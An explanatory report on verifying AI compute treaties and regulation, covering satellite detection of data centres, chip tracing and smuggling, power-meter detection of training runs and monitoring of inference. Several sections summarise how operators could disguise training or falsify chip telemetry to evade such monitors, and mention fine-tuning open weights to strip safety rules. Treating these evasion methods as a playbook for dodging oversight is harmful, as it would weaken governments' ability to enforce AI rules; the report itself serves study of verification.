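Construction of a large site gives early warning because the cleared land shows up on free, low-resolution satellite images. The sites in Epoch AI's database take from just over a year to 3.6 years from the start of construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). That warning time compares well with a reactor's, but it depends on the developer constructing a new building. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said it set up its first 100,000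 chips in Memphis in 122 days in 2024, inside a former appliance factory.

### What outside researchers have found

At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI listed 96 AI data centres whose computing equipment could draw a combined 15.1 gigawatts. The largest by computing power, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, about 35 times as many as a 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP needs.

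The database covers an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI computing power as of 3 December 2026, though the true share could be between 30 and 79 per cent. The figure was 15 per cent in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, and Koopmanschap and Barten still used 15 per cent in July 2026.

Neither figure is a detection rate. Epoch AI's researchers usually start from a company announcement, a news story, a social media post or another database, much as the FCC's agents start from a complaint, and then use images to find the exact site and measure it. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they looked like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Nobody had tried to hide the sites they found, and the missing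 half consists mostly of sites they haven't studied, such as smaller, older or foreign ones.

They have, however, found some sites by accident. While examining a Meta project in Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft data centres in the same business park. They can also measure sites in countries that don't cooperate. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing capacity. That is about 78,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 10^26 FLOP in 37 days.

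Images can also be used to check what companies announce. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines the Ajman data centre in the United Arab Emirates, which its builder, Khazna, announced in 2024 as the region's largest, and xAI's Colossus in Memphis. It found that announcements didn't match the activity on the ground, and it warns against relying on company timelines or permits alone. For example, an environmental group's thermal images from 2025 showed 33 gas turbines running at Colossus when xAI had applied for a permit for 15.

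The study concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may occupy ordinary buildings in cities and have no clear signature. It needed images with a resolution of 50 centimetres or better. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so photographing China's 9.6 million square kilometres once would cost at least $144 million, and the search would have to be repeated as new buildings went up. A government could afford this, and several have their own satellites. It would be harder to decide which buildings in the images to inspect.

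### How small can a site be and still be found?

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can detect data centres of about 10 megawatts or more, because of their cooling equipment. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts, and they normally serve very large buildings. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings over 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. A data centre with 10,000 chips fits into about 2,000 square metres, so a row of cooling towers is unusual for a building of its size.

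| H100-equivalents | Power | Training compute in 90 days | Cooling equipment outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | Very large plant, usually with a substation |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Towers or large chillers, unusual for the building's size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | Chillers like those on hotels and hospitals |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | Air-conditioning units like those on 43% of US commercial buildings |

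A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP is therefore well above the floor, and a 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP is well below it. A 10^26 FLOP run also falls below the floor if it takes more than about 290 days.

The evidence for the floor is thin. It comes from one small study by Joshua Clymer, who built an image classifier to recognise data centres from above. The classifier found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The largest of those four would have been just big enough for a 10^25 run in 90 days.

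Four misses are too few to establish the smallest site the method can detect. Perfect scores on small samples are also weak evidence, since a method that misses one large site in ten would still find all of 20 about one time in eight. Koopmanschap and Barten say that more effort might find smaller sites. On the other hand, the classifier looked for buildings that nobody had disguised.

They think deliberately hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out, though one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could do 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, three times the threshold in the revoked American order. They don't estimate the probability of finding such a site, and they say concealment is under-investigated. So nobody has a reliable value of *p*, the probability of conviction in the deterrence condition, for a government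 or company determined to hide.

Utilities' records could also help identify data centres, because they show which customers draw the same large load day and night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do this too, and the United States has 137 known cryptocurrency mines averaging 75 megawatts each. The method also requires the utility's cooperation, so it is far more useful to a domestic government than to a foreign inspector.

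*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests asking the firms that supply data centres with specialised equipment, and checking news reports and social media posts for signs of construction. It concedes that a well-hidden site whose operators keep strict secrecy would be hard to find with these methods.

### Thousands of innocent data centres

Investigators have too many candidates below the floor. An estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide draw more than 0.1 megawatts, and most have no AI chips. In 2024 more than 80 per cent of data centre power went to computing other than AI, according to Scher and Thiergart.

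Suppose there are 20,000 such data centres and ten of them are secretly training a forbidden model. A test that catches 90 per cent of violators and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest would flag nine violators and about 1,000 other sites. Inspectors would visit more than a hundred sites for each violation they found. For half the flagged sites to be violators, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 2,200.

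Combining satellite images with power records works better for separating data centres from warehouses than for separating AI data centres from the others. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the two sources are independent, so a site that escapes one may show up in the other. If a second test were as good as the first and made its mistakes independently, requiring both would leave eight real leads and about 50 false ones. But the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because both tests would flag an ordinary data centre, which has large chillers and a steady load.

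### Following the chips instead

Tracking chips avoids this problem, because almost everybody who owns thousands of AI chips bought them for AI. Scher and Thiergart, who prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings, calculate that a cluster of 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, which is probably too little to reveal the cluster. A government could spread one run across twenty such clusters, or 100,000 chips, and could easily afford it even if this raised the cost of the run by 30 per cent. Inspecting every medium-sized data centre would also mean entering classified government sites that have nothing to do with AI.

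Fewer than 20 fabrication plants make the chips. Only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory the chips need, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Scher and Thiergart would also monitor construction. They think watching data centres may be enough for domestic regulation, where companies are less able to hide and employees can report them.

Epoch AI has no legal power, but it has worked out who owns most frontier AI chips by combining chipmakers' sales figures with company statements, analysts' estimates and press reports. It traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to an owner, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. About 1.1 million of the rest went to China, and 3.4 million belong to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could identify the owners of most of these,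 which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that figure as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs 0.16 per cent of 20.2 million chips, if we count each as one H100. To rule out such a run by tracing alone, an authority would have to account for 99.84 per cent of them; Epoch AI traced 78 per cent. Even the remaining million chips would be enough for about 30 such runs at once.

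The data aren't accurate enough for that. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error that had inflated the number of chips held by "Other" owners by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent of the world total, according to its *Changelog*. The correction was as large as the whole remainder Koopmanschap and Barten expected. A regulator with a right to see sales records would do much better than researchers reading company accounts, but it would still start with millions of chips already sold, some of them resold.

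The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group quoted by commenters on *Additional research for Plan A*, estimates that a competent Chinese effort starting a year before a treaty could obtain 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. That would be 20,000 to 280,000 of today's 20 million chips, enough for 6 × 10^25 to 9 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. The group is very uncertain about its estimates.

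The proposed treaty tries to leave less room for this by requiring owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. A violator could still try to spread a run over many unregistered clusters. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which drafted the treaty, simulates such runs and proposes adding a memory limit to the definition of a cluster. The change would nearly double the violator's costs and require five times as many sites. MIRI thinks that with technicians visiting tens of thousands of sites, somebody would almost certainly talk. This seems plausible, but the simulator extrapolates to scales that nobody has tried, and the argument depends on governments having already located nearly all existing chips.

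### What smuggling does to chip tracing

American export controls, which have barred unlicensed sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, are the closest thing to a real test of chip tracking. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) were in China illegally by the end of 2025. That is about 3 per cent of the world total and a third of China's computing power. The chips could support about 20 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 FLOP if they were grouped at suitable sites, but many were shipped in small lots.

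Epoch AI estimated the figure in two ways, by counting chips diverted from lawful trade and by counting chips sold in China. The two counts should agree, because every smuggled chip has to leave the lawful trade and reach a user in China. The first method added up the chips reported in indictments and press investigations, then allowed for false allegations and undiscovered cases, which gave a median of about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by their likely sales and gave about 700,000. Dealers are fairly easy to find, because selling these chips is legal inside China and they need customers. Reporters counted between 70 and 100 dealers in 2024.

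The estimate from the export side depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI assumes 25 per cent, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent. If investigators have found 200,000 chips that really arrived, the true total is 250,000 at 80 per cent detection, 800,000 at 25 per cent and 2 million at 10 per cent. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chips, so Epoch AI drew on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

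In one of the largest cases, American prosecutors have accused employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, many of which allegedly went to China. In another, reported by Bloomberg and cited by Epoch AI, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. An auditor would find missing tablets at a drug distributor the same way, by comparing what came in with what is there. Nobody has proved that the roughly 50,000 missing processors went to China, but they would be more than enough for a 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP.

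Public records show much smaller amounts. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that studies illicit networks, searched Chinese procurement records and Asian trade data for restricted Nvidia chips. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought 56 of them for $1.7 million, and it identified 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. Together these are worth less than 1 per cent of the amount in the Supermicro indictment. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. Analysts can see more in trade totals than in individual shipments. A September 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found that trade data were consistent with more than $3 billion of chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia.

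Chip tracking is still useful despite smuggling. Most chips still go to their recorded destinations, and a violator has to pay smugglers' prices, which can be one and a half to two times the manufacturer's. Catching one regular smuggler may also expose earlier shipments, but those chips will have left long ago and may already have been used to train a model.

Tracking at TSMC and Nvidia also doesn't cover China's own chips. That gap is small for now. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

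### A known building and an unknown run

Even a perfect map of sites and chips would not show who was training what. Satellites can't see chips indoors, and their images reveal little about the chips' number and type, a point that the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz raised in 2024 and the Federation of American Scientists accepts. Thermal images can show that a site is running, but the same chips can train models or answer users' questions, and even an inspector inside the building would find it hard to tell which they were doing.

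The owner's name doesn't show who is using a data center either. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and Epoch AI says the arrangement for a given site is often secret. An unlicensed developer could likewise rent chips in a well-known data center, unless the cloud company checks what its customers are doing.

The largest sites could also complete a run quickly. If every chip at Colossus 2 worked on one model at the rate assumed above, the site would reach 10^26 FLOP in 2.6 days. The run would hardly change the site's average power use over a month.

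## Can an inspector inside a data centre tell what the chips are doing?

Training on thousands of chips makes their power draw rise and fall in a regular cycle. The chips work at high power on their own shares of the data, then all exchange results before the next step begins. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, put the length of this cycle at about a second. The working phase takes up 55 to 80 per cent of it, and power drops by about 30 per cent during the exchange. The power draw of a run that peaks at 30 megawatts would therefore drop by around 9 megawatts and recover about once a second, for weeks or months.

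Inference has no such common rhythm. Servers add new requests and drop finished ones at every step, so their power use rises and falls irregularly. An inspector could look for the pulse with a meter clamped to the building's supply cable, without reading the operator's code or data or trusting its software.

### Looking for the pulse

The pulse is harder to find because its frequency drifts. Every step has to wait for the slowest chip, so one overheated chip or congested network link can slow the whole run for seconds to hours. A simple test that looks for a peak at one fixed frequency found 98 per cent of steady runs, but only 23 per cent of runs whose frequency typically drifted by 0.4 cycles per second.

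Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy for following a faint tone as it changes pitch. It divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame it measures how far each of 23 frequency bands stands out from the typical level, as a logarithm *L*. It then searches for the path through the frames, one band per frame, with the highest score

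V = (sum of L along the path − number of bands the path moves) / 36.

A drifting pulse scores well because the path can follow it without losing many points. Noise also has peaks, but they jump between bands, and a path that follows them loses a point for every band it moves. In one example, inference scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

The researchers had no measurements from real data centres, so they tested the method on simulated power readings. Each simulated site had one main job, either training or inference, that accounted for 90 per cent of peak power, with four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs in the background. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the tracker detected at least 96 per cent of the training runs from five minutes of readings.

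The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33 per cent. Existing plans would collect data far less often. The US Energy Information Administration has proposed an annual survey of data centres of 1 megawatt or more, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026).

### What a disguise costs

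Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings. At 43 of them, the tracker still detected at least 95 per cent of five-minute windows. A later variant, the strongest disguise they found, hid 73 per cent of windows.

Frontier training runs last much longer than five minutes, so inspectors can combine windows. They would have to do so anyway, because a 1 per cent false-alarm rate over 288 windows a day would give an innocent site about three false alarms daily. For each window, let *p* be the share of innocent windows that score at least as high. The window then multiplies the evidence against the operator by

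1 / (2√p).

If only 1 per cent of innocent windows would look as suspicious as the one observed, that window multiplies the evidence by 5. A typical innocent window multiplies it by about 0.7. The test raises an alarm when the product of these factors exceeds 1,000. At an innocent site the factors average 1, so the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most one in 1,000, however long the inspectors watch. This guarantee assumes that false alarms in different windows are independent, which may not be true at a real site.

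Of 200 runs with the strongest disguise, the test caught 44 per cent within an hour and 87 per cent within a day. Nearly all the others would have gone undetected however long the inspectors watched.

A disguise also makes training less efficient. The researchers trained a small language model with and without one. With the strongest disguise, training took 93 per cent more compute to reach the same result. With another, it took 267 per cent more, and the test still caught every run within six hours. If a frontier run also needed 93 per cent more compute, matching a 10^26 FLOP run in 90 days would take about 62,000 H100s instead of 32,000. The increase may be quite different for a frontier model, because the model in the experiment had only 30 million parameters.

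The tracker detects a regular cycle, which other work can also produce. Chips may run in step during bulk inference jobs, such as putting a model through a long list of test questions. A chip's power management may also produce a cycle, and on one A100, an older Nvidia AI chip, it oscillated about 0.4 times a second. Detection fell to between 45 and 63 per cent if the building's electrical equipment almost removed the pulse before it reached the meter. The researchers also devised the simulated inference themselves and had not checked it against real measurements.

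### How much work a meter can't rule out

Some data centres will lawfully show the pulse, because their licence lets them train models below a compute threshold. Inspectors then need to know how many operations a run used. Power readings should help, since every operation uses energy. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much they help.

An inspector who knows only the total energy used can't tell whether the chips did a few energy-intensive operations or many that each used less energy. On an A100, the energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the number format. Even within one 16-bit format, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules.

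The paper's measure, β, is the largest amount of hidden computation that the power reading can't rule out, as a share of the chip's maximum in the declared format over the same time. Suppose an operator declares 16-bit work that takes up 42 per cent of an A100's capacity, or 131 trillion operations a second. That work alone could draw anywhere from 144 to 287 watts, a range of 143 watts. The chip's overhead is uncertain by another 41 watts, so up to 184 watts could be going to hidden work. If each hidden operation uses as little as 0.51 picojoules, 184 watts could power about 361 trillion of them a second. The chip's 16-bit maximum is 312 trillion, so β is 1.16. β can exceed 1 because the hidden work could use 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

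The figure of 1.16 is a worst case, which assumes that every uncertainty is as favourable to the operator as possible. In a laboratory test on an A100, a cheating run drew as much energy as an honest one while doing hidden work worth 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The true limit is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16, and the range narrows if the inspector has more information.

| What the inspector has | β |
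|---|---|
| Power readings and a check on the declared number format | 1.16 |
| Also re-runs the declared work on trusted chips | 0.34 |
| Also assumes that hidden operations cost as much energy as real AI work measured in the laboratory | 0.071 |
| Also assumes that the chip was in use the whole time | 0.059 |

Better access would help only with re-running the work, and the last two steps are assumptions about the operator. For β to drop to 0.34, the inspector must also know the chip's clock speed, because the energy per operation depends on it. Nobody has a deployable way to measure clock speed independently, and without that measurement β stays at about 1.

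If the 0.059 error held across all of Colossus 2, the Memphis data centre with 1.1 million H100-equivalents, it would leave the computing of about 65,000 of them unexplained, enough for 10^26 FLOP in about 44 days. This is only an illustration, because Kimpson and colleagues measured single chips and don't offer a formula for whole sites. As with plutonium at a reprocessing plant, the same percentage error leaves more unaccounted for as the site gets bigger.

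### Why the two results are compatible

The tracker uses only the timing of power changes, while β is based only on total energy. An operator can vary the energy per operation a good deal without changing that timing. A meter can therefore show that a large training run is under way, but the run's size may remain very uncertain.

That would be enough to enforce a ban on all training at a site that claims to do only inference, but not to enforce a licence that permits training up to 10^25 FLOP.

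Small runs at large sites could escape both methods. The tracker found every run even when training made up only 20 per cent of the load, but the researchers didn't test smaller shares. A hidden run using 5 per cent of a site's capacity would fit within the energy uncertainty, and nobody knows whether the tracker would find it.

### A probe on the chip

Measuring closer to the chip gives clearer signals. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of one H200, the H100's successor. They recorded 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work in five-second samples. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on.

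They then disguised the training in four ways, which slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent. The classifier caught three of the disguises at least 99 per cent of the time and the fourth 48 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model. An extra rule raised the detection rate for the fourth to at least 98 per cent.

A classifier trained on examples of cheating may miss a new disguise. The monitor in Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) instead learns only what the operator's declared work looks like and flags anything else. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, it flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training, disguised or not. It also caught all 188 bursts of training, between 5 seconds and 4 minutes long, that Kimpson inserted into declared inference, typically after three seconds.

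The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, monitors on all the chips in a 32,000-chip cluster would raise about 3,600 false alarms an hour. But a large training run would set off thousands of monitors at once, so inspectors could ignore isolated alarms. A bigger worry is that the chip was idle for most of those 8.8 hours and did less than half an hour of inference, so the data can't rule out six false alarms an hour on a busy chip.

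The monitor also depends on the declared work being recorded honestly. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle, which inspectors would notice at once. When the recording included undeclared training, the monitor could miss hidden runs completely. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings, spread them over several days, and regularly run known training to check that the monitor still reacts. An alarm is like an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, a reason to investigate rather than proof of a violation.

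### Re-running the work and other checks

Inspectors can also check a declaration by re-running random samples of the work the operator has recorded, using chips they trust. If 1 per cent of the declared answers are false, repeating 300 of them would have a 95 per cent chance of exposing at least one. But an operator can declare all its inference truthfully and leave a training run off the record. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore proposes combining re-running with power readings, to check that the declared work accounts for everything the chips did.

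Rerunning a computation doesn't always give exactly the same result, even when the operator reported it honestly. Different chips add numbers in different orders, so their rounding errors differ and accumulate during training. *Optimistic verifiable training by controlling hardware nondeterminism* suggests training at higher precision and rounding the results at regular intervals.

*Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) explains that checks on inference alone would suit a complete pause on training, while checks on training would let some of it continue but are arguably harder. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* lists three ways to be confident that inference checks would substantially slow training, one of which is to account for more than 95 per cent of the computation. Its writer knew of no prototype that met any of the three. Power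 readings would narrowly miss the 95 per cent even in their best case, with β at 0.059.

Mathematical proofs could replace some of the re-running. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system that lets a company commit to one model and then prove that each response came from it. Like re-running, such proofs cover only the work the company declares.

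*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (April 2026) proposes putting a tap on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world. The taps would compute a short fingerprint of all the traffic, and an auditor could later demand the data behind any fingerprint. An operator could still do a secret training run, but would struggle to send the finished model out through the cables. Taps between the chips could show what work the chips are doing, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware.

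Nvidia chips also have built-in counters for power, temperature and memory. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used them to identify training with 98.2 per cent accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent when training was disguised in the ways hardest to detect. The operator's software reads these counters, so it could also report false values. Secure logs would solve that problem, but older chips may lack the necessary features, and their owners might have to replace them.

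None of these technical checks is ready for use against a determined government. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* concluded in 2025 that operators could get around them until research made substantial progress, whereas whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need relatively little preparation. Research has increased since then, and the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) brought together more than 100 researchers and engineers. But the power meter has still been tested only in simulation, and the two studies of supply current each used a single chip.

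David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down. Better checks would allow them to reopen. David is not an expert, but the studies above support the point.

### A known site and an open door

These checks all work only at buildings that inspectors already know about, so they can help with supervision but not with finding undeclared sites. Inspectors need permission to attach equipment and keep it secure from tampering. A government that shuts inspectors out, as Iran has done at most of its nuclear sites, also ends the readings. An agreement could treat that refusal as a breach, so the other parties would at least know that something was wrong.

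Within one country, a regulator could require a meter as a condition of the licence. Because developers can rent chips, the requirement would have to cover all large AI data centres, including those whose owners don't train models. The regulator would still need cloud companies' customer records to find out who was training.

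## Are fine-tuning and inference detectable at all?

Most fine-tuning takes so little computing that nobody can detect it from outside the building, and the same is true of any single use of a model. The company that supplies the chips or the model can often see what is happening, but no such company is involved when somebody runs a published model on their own computer.

### How much computing each activity takes

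Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Running a model with *N* parameters over *D* tokens, called inference, takes about 2*ND* operations. Training takes about 6*ND*, because it also works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes another 4*ND*.

*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies these formulas to a small project that trains a 7-billion-parameter model to do better at mathematics. The project uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. For each problem, the model writes seven answers of about 2,200 tokens, which takes 2*ND* operations, and then learns from them, which takes 6*ND*. It also learns from one expert answer of 4,200 tokens. The total is 1.04 × 10^15 operations per problem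 and 6.65 × 10^19 for the whole project.

At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, one H100 would finish the project in 46 hours, drawing 1 to 1.4 kilowatts, about as much as a small electric heater. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that costs $92. Small jobs often use chips less efficiently, but even at a tenth of the assumed speed, a server with eight H100s would finish in two and a half days. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes 1.5 million times as much computation.

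The table compares the project with larger jobs, allowing 1 kilowatt per chip.

| Activity | Operations | H100s needed to finish in 30 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model | 7 × 10^19 | 1, for two days | 1 kW |
| One long task by an AI agent (50 million tokens) | 1 × 10^20 | 1, for three days | 1 kW |
| Distillation (10 billion tokens) | 6 × 10^21 | 6 | 6 kW |
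| All post-training of Olmo 3 | 3 × 10^23 | 310 | 0.3 MW |
| All training of Olmo 3 | 2 × 10^24 | 1,900 | 1.9 MW |
| Training run at the threshold in the revoked American order | 1 × 10^26 | 96,000 | 96 MW |

The second and third rows are illustrations. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps. The example assumes one with a trillion parameters, which in practice would run on many chips for a shorter time. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The model being trained here has 100 billion parameters.

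Olmo 3, an open model from the American research institute Ai2, was trained on 1,024 H100s for about 56 days, according to *Olmo 3 Technical Report Summary*. Nine of those days were post-training, which is everything after the main training, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Satellites reliably find a site only when it has about ten times as many chips as the full run used.

Post-training isn't always small. Cursor, the American maker of a programming tool, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, a model published by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. About a quarter of the total training compute went into the original Kimi model and Cursor's own training used the rest, according to Particle News' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. Cursor's share was 85 per cent for the next version, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026).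 Training runs of that size need a proper data centre, so an authority that could find large training runs would have some chance of finding them.

Fine-tuning runs might still go unrecognised. Epoch AI found that final training runs made up a minority of research and development compute at all three companies it compared, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. A developer's chips therefore spend most of their time on other work, and a few hundred doing post-training wouldn't stand out.

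Reinforcement learning also mixes training with inference. When the small model learns from its own answers, a quarter of the operations are used to write them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the two may become harder to tell apart, which would weaken methods such as the power meter that detects training by its regular pulse in power use.

### Who can see it

A cloud company knows which customer rented its chips, how many and for how long, but it may not know what the customer ran on them. It learns more if it also hosts the model and the training software. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot said Cursor had used Kimi through a training platform run by a third company, Fireworks AI. A regulator with access to Fireworks' records could have learned of the project without asking Cursor.

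A company that serves its own model to customers has the most information about how the model is used. It logs each request, counts the tokens and knows which account paid for them, but these records don't last long. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and lets some approved customers opt out of storage. An authority that began investigating two months after the model was used might find no logs. If a company uses its model only internally, on its own chips, nobody outside the company has a record of that use.

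Some developers publish their models' weights (parameters) so that anyone can download and run them. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming computer. The computer's owner can fine-tune the model or ask it anything without an internet connection, so no supplier has a log. The computer is also far below the proposed superintelligence treaty's registration limit of 16 H100s. Makers of illegal drugs, by contrast, have to deliver a product that police can seize.

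### Twenty tools and the people they stop

Companies already sell much of the technology a regulator would need to watch inference. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists twenty mechanisms: six that monitor what a model is doing, such as counting the tokens in each request; seven that verify whether the monitoring is truthful, such as proving which model produced an answer; and seven that enforce limits, such as cutting off a customer. It then checks what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon offer.

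Fifteen of the twenty have commercial technology in production at a major provider. Two more need two or three years of integration work, two need longer research, and one, measuring the energy used by each request, is speculative. The rating means only that the technology exists. A provider that counts tokens for billing doesn't send the counts to a government, which would have no independent way to check them anyway.

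Ansari also rated each mechanism against twelve kinds of opponent: the model's developer, the company or state running it (the deployer), a user, and somebody who fine-tunes it, each with low, medium or high capability.

| Opponent | Mechanisms rated adequate, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| User with low capability | 13 |
| User with medium capability | 6 |
| User with high capability | 3 |
| Deployer with high capability, such as a state | 0 |

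Seventeen mechanisms are inadequate against the state-level deployer, and three are partial. Almost all of them need the cooperation of whoever runs the model, and a state can run it on its own servers. The three partial ones are attestation from secure hardware, cryptographic signatures on an agent's actions, and limits on how many requests a customer can send. Calling the last one partial seems generous. Ansari's reason is that a deployer must go through a commercial platform to reach commercial scale, but a government using a model for its own purposes does not need to.

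Domestic regulators face an easier problem, since most of the companies they license are not states. All seven enforcement mechanisms are adequate against a deployer with low capability. Fine-tuners are harder to control, because someone with the weights can train the model to ignore its safety rules. Controls outside the model, such as a separate filter or account suspension, still work, but only if the modified model runs on the provider's platform.

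These ratings are judgements rather than test results. A second rater checked readiness for seven mechanisms, agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. Ansari alone rated the mechanisms against opponents. The ratings cover only models served by large commercial providers, so they are not evidence that private use of open weights can be detected. Ansari concludes that such use has no shared monitoring, which leaves control of the chips as the fallback.

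### What model providers saw in the distillation cases

On 8 September 2026 three American agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), accused six Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American models by large-scale distillation. MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, listed the companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, over millions of interactions since at least late 2024.

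A regulator looking for training runs would see little of this. Suppose a company collects 10 billion tokens from a trillion-parameter model and trains a 100-billion-parameter model on them. The training takes 6 × 10^21 operations, or less than two days on 100 H100s. Producing the tokens takes over three times as many, 2 × 10^22, all on the American provider's chips. But that is only about a day's work for 580 H100s, which is not unusual for a company serving millions of customers.

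The provider can see who is asking and what they ask. According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers noticed in 2024 that people allegedly linked to DeepSeek were taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service. Google found similar attempts against Gemini. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic told a House committee they had detected distillation from China on their platforms. Company disclosures came out in February 2026, two months before a White House memo and seven months before the agencies' advisory. The intelligence agencies may have known more than they published, but the companies published evidence first.

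Even a provider sees only part of it. According to CyberScoop, the Chinese companies allegedly spread their requests over different accounts and platforms, so any one account could look like an ordinary customer. A pharmacy that buys from five distributors can likewise look average to each. Legitimate customers may also send thousands of systematic questions, as when a software company tests its product. And the provider can't see what customers do with the answers.

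American AI companies also have a commercial reason to blame their rivals' progress on copying. Distillation is ordinary practice. Olmo 3's makers distilled post-training data from leading open and closed models, according to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*. The agencies object to distilling American companies' models on an industrial scale, but only the providers have the records needed to tell that apart from normal use, so outsiders can't check the companies' claims.

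### More capability without any training

*More compute, more capability* describes what the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found when it gave the same model more computing power to work on a task. The extra computing doesn't change the model's weights, so it isn't training.

Extra computing lets an agent work for longer, so it can explore and correct mistakes, or make several separate attempts. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, twenty of them have an 88 per cent chance of producing at least one success. This is most useful when the agent can check its own work, for example by running a program. In AISI's tests, the gains were large in software and cybersecurity but absent on a set of health questions, where every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

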